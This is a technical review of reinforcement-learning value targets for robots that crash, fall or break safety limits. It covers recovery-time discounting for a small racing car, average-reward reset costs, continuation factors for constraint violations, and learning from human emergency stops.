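Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained a 1/10-scale car to race on a slippery indoor track without anyone picking it up after a crash. A learned policy drives the car until it hits something. A fixed controller then backs the car away at no more than 1 metre per second and returns control after 30 steps without contact, which takes at least 1.5 seconds at 20 steps per second. On a simulated copy of the track, the average recovery took 38 steps, or 1.9 seconds.

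The reward on each step is the car's speed as a fraction of 10 metres per second. A collision subtracts ten times this scaled speed, measured just before impact. At the track's limit of 3 metres per second, the reward is therefore 0.3 per step, and a crash subtracts 3. Recovery steps give no reward, because Honda and colleagues didn't want to penalise the racing policy when another controller reversed the car.

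The fastest line passes close to the walls, so small errors in the value of a near-collision matter a lot. Honda and colleagues compared three targets for the step on which the car crashes. Suppose the car's value is 26 when no collision is near, roughly what they measured on the simulated track. It hits a wall at full speed, stops immediately, takes 38 steps to recover, and then has a value of 26 again. The discount factor is 0.99, as in their experiments.

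| What follows the crash in the target | Formula | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (termination) | r | −3 |
| Value after recovery, discounted by one step | r + γV | 22.7 |
| Value after recovery, discounted by the real time | r + γ³⁹V | 14.6 |

The exponent is 39 because the crash itself takes up one step. Honda and colleagues propose this last target, which treats the crash and the whole recovery as a single long step, as in a semi-Markov decision process.

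The three targets lead to very different driving. Carrying on safely has a value of 26, and a crash lowers this by 29 under termination, 3.3 with the one-step discount and 11.4 with the real recovery time. To avoid a corner with a 10% risk of a crash, the car would therefore give up about ten steps of full-speed driving under termination, one with the one-step discount and four with the real recovery time.

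The one-step discount is calculated in the same way as the automatic-reset error in simulators, except that here the later state really does follow from the crash. Honda and colleagues adapted the discount from *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* by Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), who trained robots that alternate between doing a task and undoing it. Patil and colleagues bootstrap whenever control passes between the two policies. They argue that setting the value to zero there would make the estimates for one policy depend on the behaviour of the other. Removing the bootstrapping significantly lowered performance in their tests. But their robots switch when time runs out or when the agent is confident of reaching its goal. None of their tasks contains an irreversible state, and they warn that the method may not suit tasks that do.

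### The hidden collision penalty

In the example, termination makes the target 17.6 lower than it would be with the real recovery time. Honda and colleagues call this gap the hidden collision penalty. It is not part of the reward the designers wrote, but it is almost six times their explicit penalty of 3.

To derive it, let m be the number of steps up to and including the collision, k the number of recovery steps, and G the return from the moment the car drives on. Recovery earns nothing, so the full return is

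return up to the collision + γᵐ⁺ᵏG

Termination keeps only the return up to the collision. The hidden penalty is therefore γᵐ⁺ᵏG, which gets larger as k gets smaller.

That may sound backwards, since a quick recovery ought to make a crash cheaper. It does make the real crash cheaper. If recovery were instant, the crash would cost only its explicit penalty. With k recovery steps, it also costs (1 − γᵏ)γᵐG, the loss from having to wait. Termination subtracts all of γᵐG however long the wait is, so the faster the car recovers, the more of that subtraction is unjustified. These are the shares at γ = 0.99:

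| Recovery time | Share of later value really lost | Share removed by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 0% | 100% |
| 10 steps (0.5 seconds) | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| 38 steps (1.9 seconds) | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| 160 steps (8 seconds) | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| 640 steps (32 seconds) | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Never | 100% | 0% |

Terminating the episode at the crash is correct if the car, like the wrecked machine, never recovers. At this discount factor, it is also nearly correct if the car takes half a minute to recover.

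A designer can't cancel the hidden penalty by lowering the explicit one, because G changes as the car learns. The hidden penalty is 3.4 for a beginner whose value after recovery is 5, and 17.6 for a good driver whose value is 26.

### Results on simulated tracks

The main experiments used TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans a few steps ahead with a learned model and uses its critic to estimate the return after that. Honda and colleagues trained five cars per method on each of three simulated courses: the copy of their laboratory track (LabTrack-Sim) and scaled-down versions of the Moscow Raceway and Oschersleben circuits. They then tested each car from ten starting points without the recovery controller, ending each test after 500 steps or at the first collision. Each cell gives the average return, followed by the share of tests that ended in a collision.

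| Target after a collision | LabTrack-Sim | Moscow | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 52.9 / 0.70 | 136.3 / 0.87 | 161.9 / 0.73 |
| One-step discount | 11.1 / 1.00 | 84.5 / 1.00 | 52.7 / 1.00 |
| Real recovery time, with reward centering | 139.7 / 0.03 | 234.8 / 0.30 | 220.7 / 0.33 |
| Real recovery time alone | 47.4 / 0.50 | 130.6 / 0.97 | 83.9 / 0.93 |
| Zero, with reward centering | 18.2 / 0.23 | 110.7 / 0.73 | 118.9 / 0.63 |

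The full method earned 139.7 on LabTrack-Sim, close to the 150 that 500 steps at the speed limit would earn. A conventional controller that plans one second ahead with a physical model never crashed there, but it earned only 7.6 because it stopped in front of walls.

The one-step discount failed for the expected reason. Recovery cost almost nothing, so the cars drove too aggressively and crashed in every test.

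The result for termination is stranger, because a hidden penalty should make a car too cautious. Yet cars trained this way crashed in 70% of their tests on LabTrack-Sim, against 3% with the full method. The test also favours termination in principle, because neither the test nor the terminal target gives credit for anything after the first collision. So a better match between target and test can't explain why the full method led to fewer crashes.

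To find the explanation, Honda and colleagues collected 3,456 simulated runs and compared each critic's estimates with the returns it was supposed to predict. With termination, the true return drops almost to zero just before a collision. The critic smoothed out this drop, so its estimates were least accurate where the car had to decide whether to brake. With the real recovery time, the return falls by only about a third, and the critic followed it more closely. They conclude that their target is easier to learn, which matches the earlier warning about large penalties.

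A further test shows the limits of this fit. They changed the recovery time in the recorded runs, trained small critics on the results, and measured how much of the post-recovery value each critic still assigned to the crash. With their target, the share fell from 0.80 at 30 steps to 0.31 at 640 steps. The trend is right, but the formula gives 0.74 and 0.002, because a crash that disables the car for 640 steps (32 seconds) should remove nearly all of the later value. The critic would also overestimate the value after a crash whose damage lasts longer than that.

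### The part played by reward centering

Without reward centering, the new target scored below plain termination on all three courses, and on LabTrack-Sim its return rose during training and then declined.

Reward centering subtracts an estimate of the average reward, r̄, from every reward. A learner that treats no state as terminal has to estimate very long sums of rewards, and most of each sum is the same in every state. If the car averages 0.26 per step, about 26 of every state's value comes from that average, while the difference between a good and a bad steering angle may be less than 1. Centering removes the common part, so the network mainly has to learn the differences.

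For a step that takes L steps of real time, the centred target is

y = r − r̄(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ) + γᴸV(s′)

With L = 39 and r̄ = 0.26, the subtraction comes to 8.4. Discounting over the crash step and the 38-step recovery reduces a value of 26 by the same amount. The centred version accounts for lost time through a direct penalty for each step the car isn't driving.

Other tests confirm that a large common component impairs learning. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) added 100 to every reward in simulated robot tasks without episodes. This should not change the ranking of policies in such tasks, yet almost every combination of task and algorithm failed badly. Centering improved or preserved performance in every test.

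In a task with terminations, subtracting a constant from the reward changes the problem, as it did for the imitation rewards. This makes the last row of the table hard to interpret. Subtracting a positive average should make crashing look better, but the cars trained with termination and centering learned to drive cautiously, settling at 0.59 metres per second on LabTrack-Sim. The ablation still shows that centering alone can't account for the gain.

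The results also depend on the learning algorithm. When SAC replaced TD-MPC2, the new method raised the return from 7.1 to 14.1 on LabTrack-Sim and from 177.4 to 185.6 on the Moscow course, but lowered it from 256.5 to 186.8 at Oschersleben. SAC with ordinary termination had the best score of any method on that course. Honda and colleagues note that SAC's policy follows the critic's slope directly, whereas TD-MPC2 uses its critic only at the end of a short plan, but they leave the analysis to future work.

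### The real car

On the real track, a loop of about 13 metres, the researchers trained one car with termination and one with the full method, but did not try the one-step discount. From ten starting points, with the recovery controller switched on, the full-method car scored 68.3 in 500 steps and averaged 2.0 metres per second. The termination car scored 3.9 and averaged 1.36 metres per second. When a person placed the car and each test ended at the first collision, the full-method car scored 73.3 and the termination car scored 2.2.

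These differences are large, but each method was trained only once, and reinforcement learning often gives very different results from one run to the next. In simulation, the returns with termination on LabTrack-Sim had a mean of 53 and a standard deviation of 64. The real car's results also varied widely, with a mean of 73.3 and a standard deviation of 61. After further training on a larger course of about 40 metres, the car covered an average of 20.5 metres per test, or about half a lap.

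The method also assumes that every collision is recoverable. Honda and colleagues state this as a limitation and leave irrecoverable failures to future work. Adding a term to the formula would not be enough to handle these failures, because the learner stores each crash together with the state in which the racing policy next acts. If a crash breaks an axle, the racing policy never acts again, so there is no complete step to store. The worst crash of the experiment would then be missing from the data, and the critic would go on valuing similar crashes as if they caused only a two-second delay.

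### More collisions in the data, the same value after each

A researcher can let a robot continue after a collision while the learner counts no value from what happens afterwards. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* applies this to robots that navigate to a goal among obstacles. The usual training program moves the robot to a new scene after its first collision. Here the robot continues in the same scene until it has collided K times, but the learner still treats every collision as a termination, with a reward of −10.

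If the first step after a collision leads to another collision, the program stores it as one more example of an unsafe action. Otherwise the program leaves it out, since a robot in use would never get to take that step. The robot therefore practises in the difficult spot without reducing the penalty for the collision.

With K = 2, the robots reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than with immediate resets, averaged over ten training runs. After 50,000 steps, they succeeded 96% of the time in the training scene and 80% in a new one, compared with 93% and 74% for immediate resets. With K = 50, they did worse than with immediate resets throughout training. The paper attributes this to near-identical collisions filling the replay buffer. In runs that filtered out such repeats, robots with K = 50 produced 5,587 collisions, 94% of which were discarded, compared with 231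 collisions for K = 2.

Honda and colleagues note that this scheme reduces to their termination method when there are no resets to a new scene. The two papers assume different uses. A delivery robot that hits a chair has failed, no matter how quickly it could drive on, whereas a racing car with its own recovery controller has only lost two seconds.

### One fall and an average of zero

Discounting keeps the cost of any failure finite. Some researchers prefer to drop the discount factor and maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited future. The target then becomes

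y = r − ρ + V(s′)

where ρ is the policy's average reward. V now measures how much better or worse than average the future looks from a given state.

*RVI-SAC* (Hisaki and Ono, 2024) adapts SAC to this goal. It uses a slowly updated average of the critic's values as its running estimate of ρ. This is possible because average-reward values are determined only up to a constant, which can be chosen so that their average equals ρ.

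The approach fails when a robot can fall and stay down. Suppose a robot earns 5 per step for 1,000 steps, then falls and enters an absorbing state with zero reward. Its average reward per step is 5 over the first thousand steps, 0.005 over the first million, and zero in the limit. The limit is zero however long the robot walks before falling, because its total reward stops growing while the number of steps does not.

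A careful robot with a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling on each step is still certain to fall eventually, and its chance of staying up for a million steps is about 0.005%. Its long-run average reward is zero, the same as for a robot that falls every hundred steps, so the average-reward criterion can't rank the two. The unlimited penalty described earlier has the same drawback.

So Hisaki and Ono put the robot back on its feet. When it falls, the program returns it to a starting state, subtracts a reset cost from the reward, and records the step as if it had led from the fall straight to the start. The task never ends, and the average becomes

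reward per step − reset cost × falls per step

They took this arrangement from *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021), which fixed the penalty at 100. A simulated humanoid trained with that paper's average-reward algorithm finished all ten test runs of 10,000 steps without falling. When a humanoid was trained with TRPO, a related algorithm that used discounting, the median run lasted 452.5 steps.

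### Choosing a number of falls instead of a cost

A fixed reset penalty is hard to choose because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. Suppose a running robot earns 6 per step and falls every 100 steps, while a walking robot earns 5 per step and falls every 10,000. With a reset penalty of 10, the runner averages 5.9 per step and the walker 4.999. They average the same when the penalty is about 101. Multiplying all the ordinary rewards by ten, perhaps just to change the units, would raise that break-even penalty to about 1,010.

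Zhang and Ross report that their results hardly depended on the reset cost. But Hisaki and Ono tried fixed costs of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on Ant and found that the choice mattered. A cost of 10 worked better than all the others, including the 100 that Zhang and Ross had used.

Their remedy is to let the designer state how often the robot may fall, which doesn't depend on the reward scale. The learner maximises average reward subject to a limit ε on the number of falls per step. A second critic estimates the current frequency from a reward of 1 for every reset and 0 otherwise. If the estimate is above ε, the program raises the reset cost, and if it is below, the program lowers it. With ε = 0.001, the value in their experiments, the runner falls ten times too often. The cost therefore rises until the learner starts to prefer the walker, at around 101. (The paper's general formula has the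 wrong sign in front of one term, but the update rule in its appendix is correct.)

Hisaki and Ono ran the method on the four standard walking tasks in which robots can fall: Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. Over ten training runs per task, it matched or beat SAC with the best of three discount factors on all four. It also beat ARO-DDPG, an earlier average-reward algorithm. The reset cost could have produced these gains by itself, so they added the same automatic cost to SAC and ARO-DDPG. Their method still performed better on all four tasks, which suggests that the average-reward criterion also helped.

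The limit on falls is a design choice that depends on the robot's use. Setting ε = 0.001 allows one fall per 1,000 steps, the maximum length of an episode in these experiments. Once the robot meets the limit, the penalty for a fall starts to drop, perhaps to zero. That is sensible for a simulated robot that can get up without repairs. If each fall required a week of repairs, a designer would want the robot to keep reducing its falls even after it met the limit.

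In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) instead tie the penalty to the robot's recent rewards. Their program sets it to about ten times the average reward and updates it slowly, so a fall cancels the reward from about ten ordinary steps. This adapts to the reward scale, but the rule as written would turn the penalty into a bonus if the average reward were negative, as it may be early in training. They say that even how to define the best reset penalty is an open question.

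### Resets that the robot will have in use

The question is settled if the reset is a real event with a known cost. Wan and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that gets tangled in cables and asks someone to carry it back to its charging dock. The reset cost is the owner's time. A robot that asks for help twice a year may be better than one that avoids every room with a cable in it, but a learner can discover this only if its value estimates include the cleaning it does after the rescue.

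When resets carry only a small penalty, the best policy may fail often. Wan and colleagues trained robots on ordinary episodes and on a version in which the robot restarts after a fall with a penalty of 10 and continues to earn reward. They then ran both policies for 10,000 steps with restarts. For the simulated humanoid trained by SAC, the episodic policy earned an average of 6.16 per step and fell 1.4 times, while the policy trained with restarts earned 8.01 per step and fell 163.5 times.

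The score of 8.01 is better only with restarts, and the order reverses without them. If falls are equally likely at every step, the policy trained with restarts lasts about 61 steps and earns 490 before its first fall. The episodic policy lasts about 7,100 steps and earns 44,000, about ninety times as much.

A higher reset cost can reduce this risk, sometimes with almost no loss of reward. When Wan and colleagues raised the cost from 1 to 100, the humanoid's falls dropped from 215 to 2.2 per 10,000 steps, and its reward per step, excluding the cost, barely changed (7.64 and 7.61). The effect wasn't reliable, though. Walker2d, also trained by SAC, averaged 76 falls at the lower cost and 198 at the higher one, with very wide margins of error. A cost of 100 is also tiny compared with a permanent loss. For a robot that earns 5 per step, it equals the reward from 20 steps of walking. If the robot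 was supposed to work for another million steps, a fall that permanently disables it loses 5 million.

Laboratory resets are still useful when the finished robot won't have them. In five tasks with no resets, Wan and colleagues found that four common algorithms often got stuck or wandered into unfamiliar states. In three of the tasks, none of the algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs. Occasional random resets helped considerably. The program can use such resets to collect data without letting them affect its value estimates. It treats each failure as a termination, as the navigation robots did, and if nothing has gone wrong, it computes the target from the state before the reset.

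Some robots can learn to get up after a fall. *Stubborn* (2026), a method for humanoids, lets an episode continue after the robot loses its balance, with a fixed probability of ending it at each step while the robot remains too far from the intended motion. A probability of 0.01, for example, gives the robot 100 steps on average to get up. If the probability is too high, the episode ends before the robot can learn to stand. Once learned, getting up is part of the policy, so the robot can also do it outside the laboratory. Hopper can't learn this because its body can't stand up again after a fall.

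A test should use the reset rule that will apply in practice, whatever rule the training used. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) compares robot bodies and scores each one under several reset rules, including one in which a fall doesn't end the episode, because the training rule can change which body looks best. Honda and colleagues tested their real car both with its recovery controller and with a stop at the first collision, but neither test included a crash that the car could not drive away from. A car that will have both recoverable and disabling crashes needs two value targets. For a scrape, the target is the value after recovery, discounted for the time lost, and for a broken axle it is zero.

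## Safety violations treated as a chance of ending

Many safety violations are more serious than a scrape but less serious than a broken axle. A robot that overloads a motor for a fraction of a second usually keeps walking, but every overload risks burning out the motor. Ending the episode at the overload treats the motor as lost, while ignoring the overload treats it as harmless. As a compromise, the simulator can keep running while the learner multiplies the value of what follows by a continuation factor between 0 and 1.

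### A separate discount for each step

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, lets the discount factor depend on the state, the action and the next state. The target is then

y = r + γ(s, a, s′)V(s′)

and termination is simply a step with a discount factor of 0. White's example is a chain of three states that the agent finishes by moving right from the last one. This move leads straight back to the first state with a discount factor of 0, so the value of the fresh start never enters the old episode's return. The theory no longer needs an absorbing state.

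The zero discount has to be assigned to a step rather than a state, as White shows with a simulated taxi that must pick up and deliver a passenger. The taxi receives a reward of −1 on most steps, with a slightly larger penalty for turning. In one version, the discount factor was 0 whenever the taxi was at the pickup platform with the passenger aboard. After collecting the passenger, the taxi kept leaving the platform and coming back, because each arrival cut off the negative rewards from the rest of the journey.

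White also tried discount factors just above 0, which the paper calls soft termination. With a factor of 0 for the pickup, the taxi took the route with the fewest turns to the passenger but had to turn more afterwards, for a total of −8. With a factor of 0.1, a tenth of the later value counted, which was enough to decide between two nearly equal routes. The taxi then approached from a better direction and scored −7.7.

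### What one violation costs

For safety violations, the methods below apply a continuation factor α to the reward on the current step as well as to the future:

y = α(r + γV(s′))

With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the future after the current step is worth 99. A factor of 0.9 removes 9.9 of that, and a factor of zero removes all 99. (The current reward also shrinks, by 0.1 or 1.)

The factor can be read as the probability that the episode continues after a violation. If the program ended the episode at random after one violation in ten, the average return would be the same as with a factor of 0.9. Multiplying by 0.9 instead avoids the randomness and lets the recording continue, so the learner also gets data on how to recover.

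An agent that breaks the limit on every step has a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9) = 8.3 instead of 100. A violation can still be worthwhile in this example if the reward on that step exceeds 12.1, because 0.9 × (12.1 + 99) = 100.

### Ending at the first violation

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses the strictest version, in which the first violation ends the episode. The agent then enters an absorbing state and receives a one-off termination reward. The paper proves that, for deterministic tasks of fixed length, if this reward is low enough, the best policy under early termination is also the best policy that respects the safety limits.

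In Sun and colleagues' maze, the agent has 32 steps to reach a goal without touching lava, and it gets a reward of −0.1 on every step until it arrives. They set the termination reward to −10. If it were zero, the agent would get a higher return by stepping into the lava early than by wandering.

Ending episodes early saves the agent from learning about places that a good policy never visits. But it also keeps the agent near its starting point, because random movement soon leads into the lava. To help the agent cope with unfamiliar states, one version of TD3 includes an additional network that summarises the last few steps. This version succeeded 10 times out of 10 in an easy maze and 8 out of 10 in a hard one. Ordinary TD3 succeeded 2 times out of 10 in both, and two methods designed for constrained tasks succeeded at most 4 times.

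The published pseudocode leaves the end flag out of the target. A learner that followed it literally would use the critic's estimate for a state inside the lava, and no recorded step starts from such a state. The actual program is based on standard TD3 code, so it probably includes the flag.

Sun and colleagues also ended episodes at the first violation in tasks that permit a limited number of them. This worked well on their benchmarks, but they give a counterexample in which an agent starts inside a ring of forbidden ground and may cross it once. If every crossing ends the episode, the agent never learns what to do on the other side.

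### Sixty limits on one robot

A legged robot has the same difficulty from the start of training. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 limits on joint torques, speeds, contact forces and style of movement. An untrained robot nearly always breaks at least one of them. If any violation sets the factor to zero, every action has a value of zero, so the learner can't tell which is better.

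Constraints as Terminations sets a termination probability δ at each step and uses 1 − δ as the continuation factor. For each limit, it divides the size of the violation by a running average of the largest recent violations, caps the result at 1 and multiplies it by a maximum probability. The largest of these products becomes δ. The maximum probability is 1 for knee or body collisions and for hard foot impacts. For all other limits, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

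If the maximum chance of ending is 0.25, an action that breaks a limit by the full amount keeps 75% of its value, and one that breaks it by half as much keeps 87.5%. The learner can therefore improve while it is still breaking limits.

In simulation on flat ground, the researchers compared four methods over four training runs each.

| Method | Reward | Time with a joint over its torque limit |
|---|---|---|
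| Any violation ends all future reward | 0 | Not reported |
| Graded, but with a maximum of 1 for every limit | 0 | Not applicable |
| N-P3O, a method with a separate penalty for violations | 593.2 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 682.9 | 0.5% |

The first row is only a partial test of the earlier method, because it includes the rule for ending but not the extra network that Sun and colleagues used to deal with limited exploration.

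The trained policies also worked on the real robot, which crossed stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body in 79.4% of attempts, with a joint over its torque limit 0.5% of the time. It succeeded in 42.5% of attempts to climb the stairs sideways, and often did not start climbing. When the researchers also counted failing to follow the speed command as a violation, success at climbing sideways rose to 85%, and torque violations across the whole course rose to 1.7%.

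The running average keeps the signal strong as violations shrink, but it also means δ doesn't measure damage. Suppose a joint exceeds its limit by 1 newton metre. With a maximum δ of 0.25, δ is 0.125 if the average of recent maxima is 2 newton metres, but 0.025 if the average is 10 because the robot's recent violations were larger.

The method remains in use for space robots. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to a legged robot with an arm. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies it to catching tumbling objects.

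### Survival as a constraint

These methods left open what problem a continuation factor solves. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) defines that problem exactly. A process survives each step with probability α and is evaluated at a random step, with each step γ times as likely to be chosen as the one before. The agent maximises its expected reward at that step, and the reward counts only if the process has survived until then. The designer can also require the probability of survival to be at least ρ.

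The standard way to enforce such a requirement is to add a term with an adjustable weight η. Here that term turns out to be the same as adding η to every reward. The target becomes

y = α(r + η) + (1 − d)γαV(s′)

where d is the usual end flag, 1 at a true end and 0 at a time limit. A violation removes only a share of the later value and never resets the simulator.

The continuation factor is

α = exp(−λ × violation)

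where λ sets how severe the discounting is. At λ = 0.2, a violation of size 1 gives a factor of 0.82. Successive factors multiply, so their combined effect depends only on the sum of the violations, and a total of about 3.5 halves the value of whatever comes later. The program stores the original rewards and violations and calculates α when it trains on a step, so old data always follow the current λ.

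Milosevic and colleagues built two algorithms that differ in what happens after an imagined end. Both include a term that compares the policy's choices with those of a reference policy. AS-SAC, based on soft actor-critic, treats the end as an absorbing state with no further choices, so this term shrinks along with the reward. VT-MPO, based on an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, treats the controller as still acting after the reward stops, so the term keeps its ordinary discount.

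With this choice, adding a constant to the rewards can again change which policy is best. In AS-SAC, the comparison term subtracts a constant at each step. Ordinary soft actor-critic can ignore this constant because it lowers all values equally, but with a continuation factor, the policy influences how many steps count. In a two-action example, one action earns 0.4 and continues, and the other earns nothing and stops. The best policy continues 71% of the time with the constant included and 98% of the time without it.

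### Walking with 90 muscles

The main application was teaching simulated human bodies to walk naturally. The reward was 1 minus muscular effort, and a violation meant breaking a limit on speed, joint torques, the force of each footstep or the number of muscles in use. The researchers raised λ from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million of 100 million steps and left η at zero, because the 1 in the reward already rewards the agent for surviving.

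The researchers compared VT-MPO with Effort Weight Adaptation (EWA), a specialised method that keeps adjusting how heavily effort counts. They scored each method on how closely its gait matched recordings of people, which neither method trained on. Over three runs per method, the best averages with 18 muscles were 75.9% for VT-MPO and 75.8% for EWA. They were 70.1% and 69.3% with 22 muscles, and 62.9% and 64.6% with 90. VT-MPO trained more steadily. With 90 muscles, it reached its best result after 21 million steps, while EWA took 90 million, but the researchers warn against treating this as a measure of learning speed.

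A graded factor suits these limits because violations are usually reversible. A person who walks slightly too fast for one step can slow down on the next.

### Where the factor failed

Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, was a harder test because it limits the total cost of violations to 25 per episode. Its rewards can be negative, so the researchers set η to 0.1. They trained each method five times for a million steps, with λ rising to 0.9. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the cost. MPO is the algorithm VT-MPO builds on, and it has no safety limit.

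| Task | MPO | VT-MPO | AS-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,136 / 254 | 829 / 1.3 | 2,779 / 0.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,654 / 979 | 2,021 / 1.6 | 2,608 / 0.2 |
| Humanoid | 2,395 / 1.2 | 2,683 / 0.3 | 5,549 / 0.0 |
| Hopper | 1,643 / 410 | 1,293 / 0.2 | 681 / 3.5 |
| RacecarCircle | 1.1 / 10.8 | 1.0 / 7.3 | 26.6 / 22.6 |
| PointPush | 6.3 / 36.3 | 1.8 / 13.4 | −0.3 / 80.7 |
| PointGoal | 28.0 / 56.5 | 15.6 / 59.6 | 25.6 / 57.6 |
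| CarButton | 26.0 / 250 | 15.5 / 303 | 0.1 / 311 |

VT-MPO stayed within the limit on six tasks and AS-SAC on five. In PointGoal and CarButton, both methods had slightly more violations than the algorithm with no safety limit. With 3 million steps, AS-SAC met the limit in both tasks, but its reward in CarButton was −1.6.

The survival bonus may explain some of the low rewards, though it doesn't explain why violations stayed so high. A bonus of η = 0.1 per step adds up to 100 over 1,000 steps, while the best reward in CarButton was 26. An agent that only avoids violations can therefore collect most of the available value.

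Milosevic and colleagues point out that survival probability doesn't always reflect total cost. A survival factor can't fall below zero, so all violations beyond a certain size reduce survival equally. At λ = 0.2, a 10% chance of a violation of size 50 and a 10% chance of one of size 5,000 both give a survival probability of 0.9, although the expected total costs are 5 and 500.

In the HalfCheetah task, where the violation is running too fast, behaviour can change abruptly with λ. With AS-SAC and λ fixed at 0.005, the robot earned a total reward of 8,797 and broke the limit almost constantly, with a cost of 975. At 0.05 it earned 2,918 with a cost of 2.2. A rough calculation, assuming 1,000 steps per episode and a violation of size 1 on every fast step, predicts this switch. Running fast has a discounted value of about 590 at the lower λ and 140 at the higher one, while keeping to the limit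 is worth about 290 at either. The two behaviours have equal value at a λ of about 0.02.

### Permanent damage at a graded price

A continuation factor is correct when it equals the real probability that the machine survives. If one overload in ten burns out the motor and the simulator doesn't model this, the factor should be 0.9. But if every overload ruins the motor, the agent should accept one only for an immediate reward of at least 100, and a factor of 0.9 lowers that threshold to 12.1. The experimenters chose λ and the maximum probabilities to make training work, not to match failure rates. Milosevic and colleagues say that their imagined end is distinct from a physical failure.

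If the simulator models the damage and keeps running, the factor matters much less. In the earlier example of the wrecked machine, the critic learns that the wreck is worth zero, and the target for the shortcut is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 instead of 4.

The penalty for a violation also depends on the agent's remaining reward. With a continuation factor of 0.9, the same overload carries a penalty of 9.9 for a skilled robot with a remaining reward of 99, but only 1 for a beginner with a remaining reward of 10. This is reasonable if the only loss is the robot's own later reward. If the robot injures someone, the harm is the same in both cases, and a fixed penalty represents it better. With a continuation factor, the penalty for an injury can never exceed the robot's remaining reward.

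When the future has a negative value, the penalty for a violation becomes a bonus. Suppose walking takes an effort of 0.1 per step. If the reward is 1 minus effort, the future after the current step is worth 89.1, and a violation that multiplies it by 0.9 removes 8.9. If the designer leaves out the 1, the future is worth −9.9, and the violation raises it to −8.9. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume non-negative rewards, which rules this out, though they say they do so for simplicity. The η of 0.1 in Safety Gymnasium only partly fixes the problem, because a robot that expects to average less than −0.1 per step still gains from a violation.

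Even with positive rewards, the best policy may still break some limits. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* notes that the robot will break a soft limit whenever the extra reward exceeds the expected loss from termination. It adds that only the worst violation on each step counts, so a robot that is already breaking one limit badly can break others without further penalty. Milosevic and colleagues say that a low factor discourages an action without prohibiting it. Where an unsafe action must never happen, they recommend adding or switching to a method that can guarantee this, such as a shield that intervenes before the robot acts.

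## Emergency stops that prevent the catastrophe

The simplest kind of shield is a person who watches the robot work and presses a button to halt it when something looks wrong. If the supervisor is good, the recordings contain many stops but no catastrophes, so the learner has to estimate how bad hitting a wall is from data in which the robot never hits one.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, study what a robot can learn from recorded emergency stops. A stop includes no correction or explanation. In their example, the supervisor may press the button because the robot is about to hit a wall, has taken a harmless wrong turn, or is stuck. Some supervisors would press it in only one of these cases, and the data don't show which case prompted the stop.

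### One point per stop

The learner gets a reward of −1 on the step that triggers a stop and 0 on every other step. It gets no reward for the task itself, because the method is for tasks that have no specified reward.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, had already used this reward for robots whose supervisor takes over the controls. They argue that people find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision gives a poor demonstration of driving, but the timing of the braking shows that the car had already gone wrong.

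The highest possible value under this reward is zero, which a spacecraft gets whether it lands perfectly or hovers forever. To separate the two, Pronovost and colleagues start from a prior policy, which might come from imitating experts or training in a simulator, and penalize the new policy for departing from it. The penalty on each step is ω times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of action probabilities differ. With ω = 0, the method reduces to RLIF.

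The two methods behaved differently in Lunar Lander, where a simulated craft has to touch down safely. In one set of tests, a fixed rule stopped the craft whenever it entered a range of positions or speeds that an expert pilot never enters. Both methods learned to avoid the stops, but RLIF did so by keeping the craft away from the ground, while the method with the prior policy landed it.

At their usual setting of ω = 0.001, a control that differs by 0.2 from the prior's choice incurs a penalty of 0.008 per step. If the learner hovers forever with γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties add up to 0.8, slightly less than the penalty for one stop. The learner should therefore attempt a landing if the estimated probability of a stop is below 0.8.

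The prior policy has to make up for whatever the stops don't cover. When the stopping rule covered only horizontal position, the craft sometimes crashed into the ground even with the prior policy. A crash that triggers no stop has a reward of 0, the same as a perfect touchdown. A prior policy that landed about half the time but had learned only from stops gave no meaningful benefit over RLIF.

With a useful prior, the method landed in 99% of tests whether the supervisor's stops came promptly or 32 steps late. RLIF's landing rate fell from 62% with prompt stops to 1% with late ones.

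### Termination or truncation

The episode ends at a stop, so the designer has to choose between two targets:

y = −1 (termination)

y = −1 + γV(s′) (truncation)

where s′ is the state in which the robot halted. Pronovost and colleagues devote an appendix to this choice and recommend truncation, for a theoretical reason and a practical one.

The theoretical reason is that the fine-tuning method assumes actions have the same consequences before and after fine-tuning. It treats the prior policy as the best policy for some unknown reward, and adds the penalties for stops to that reward without ever working out what it is. Termination violates the assumption, because an action that used to lead to the next position on the road now leads to an absorbing state. The prior policy was therefore suited to a different problem, so the proofs no longer apply.

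In practice, they found that termination upset the balance between the stops and the prior policy. Ending the episode forfeits all later reward, and this loss outweighed everything else in the objective.

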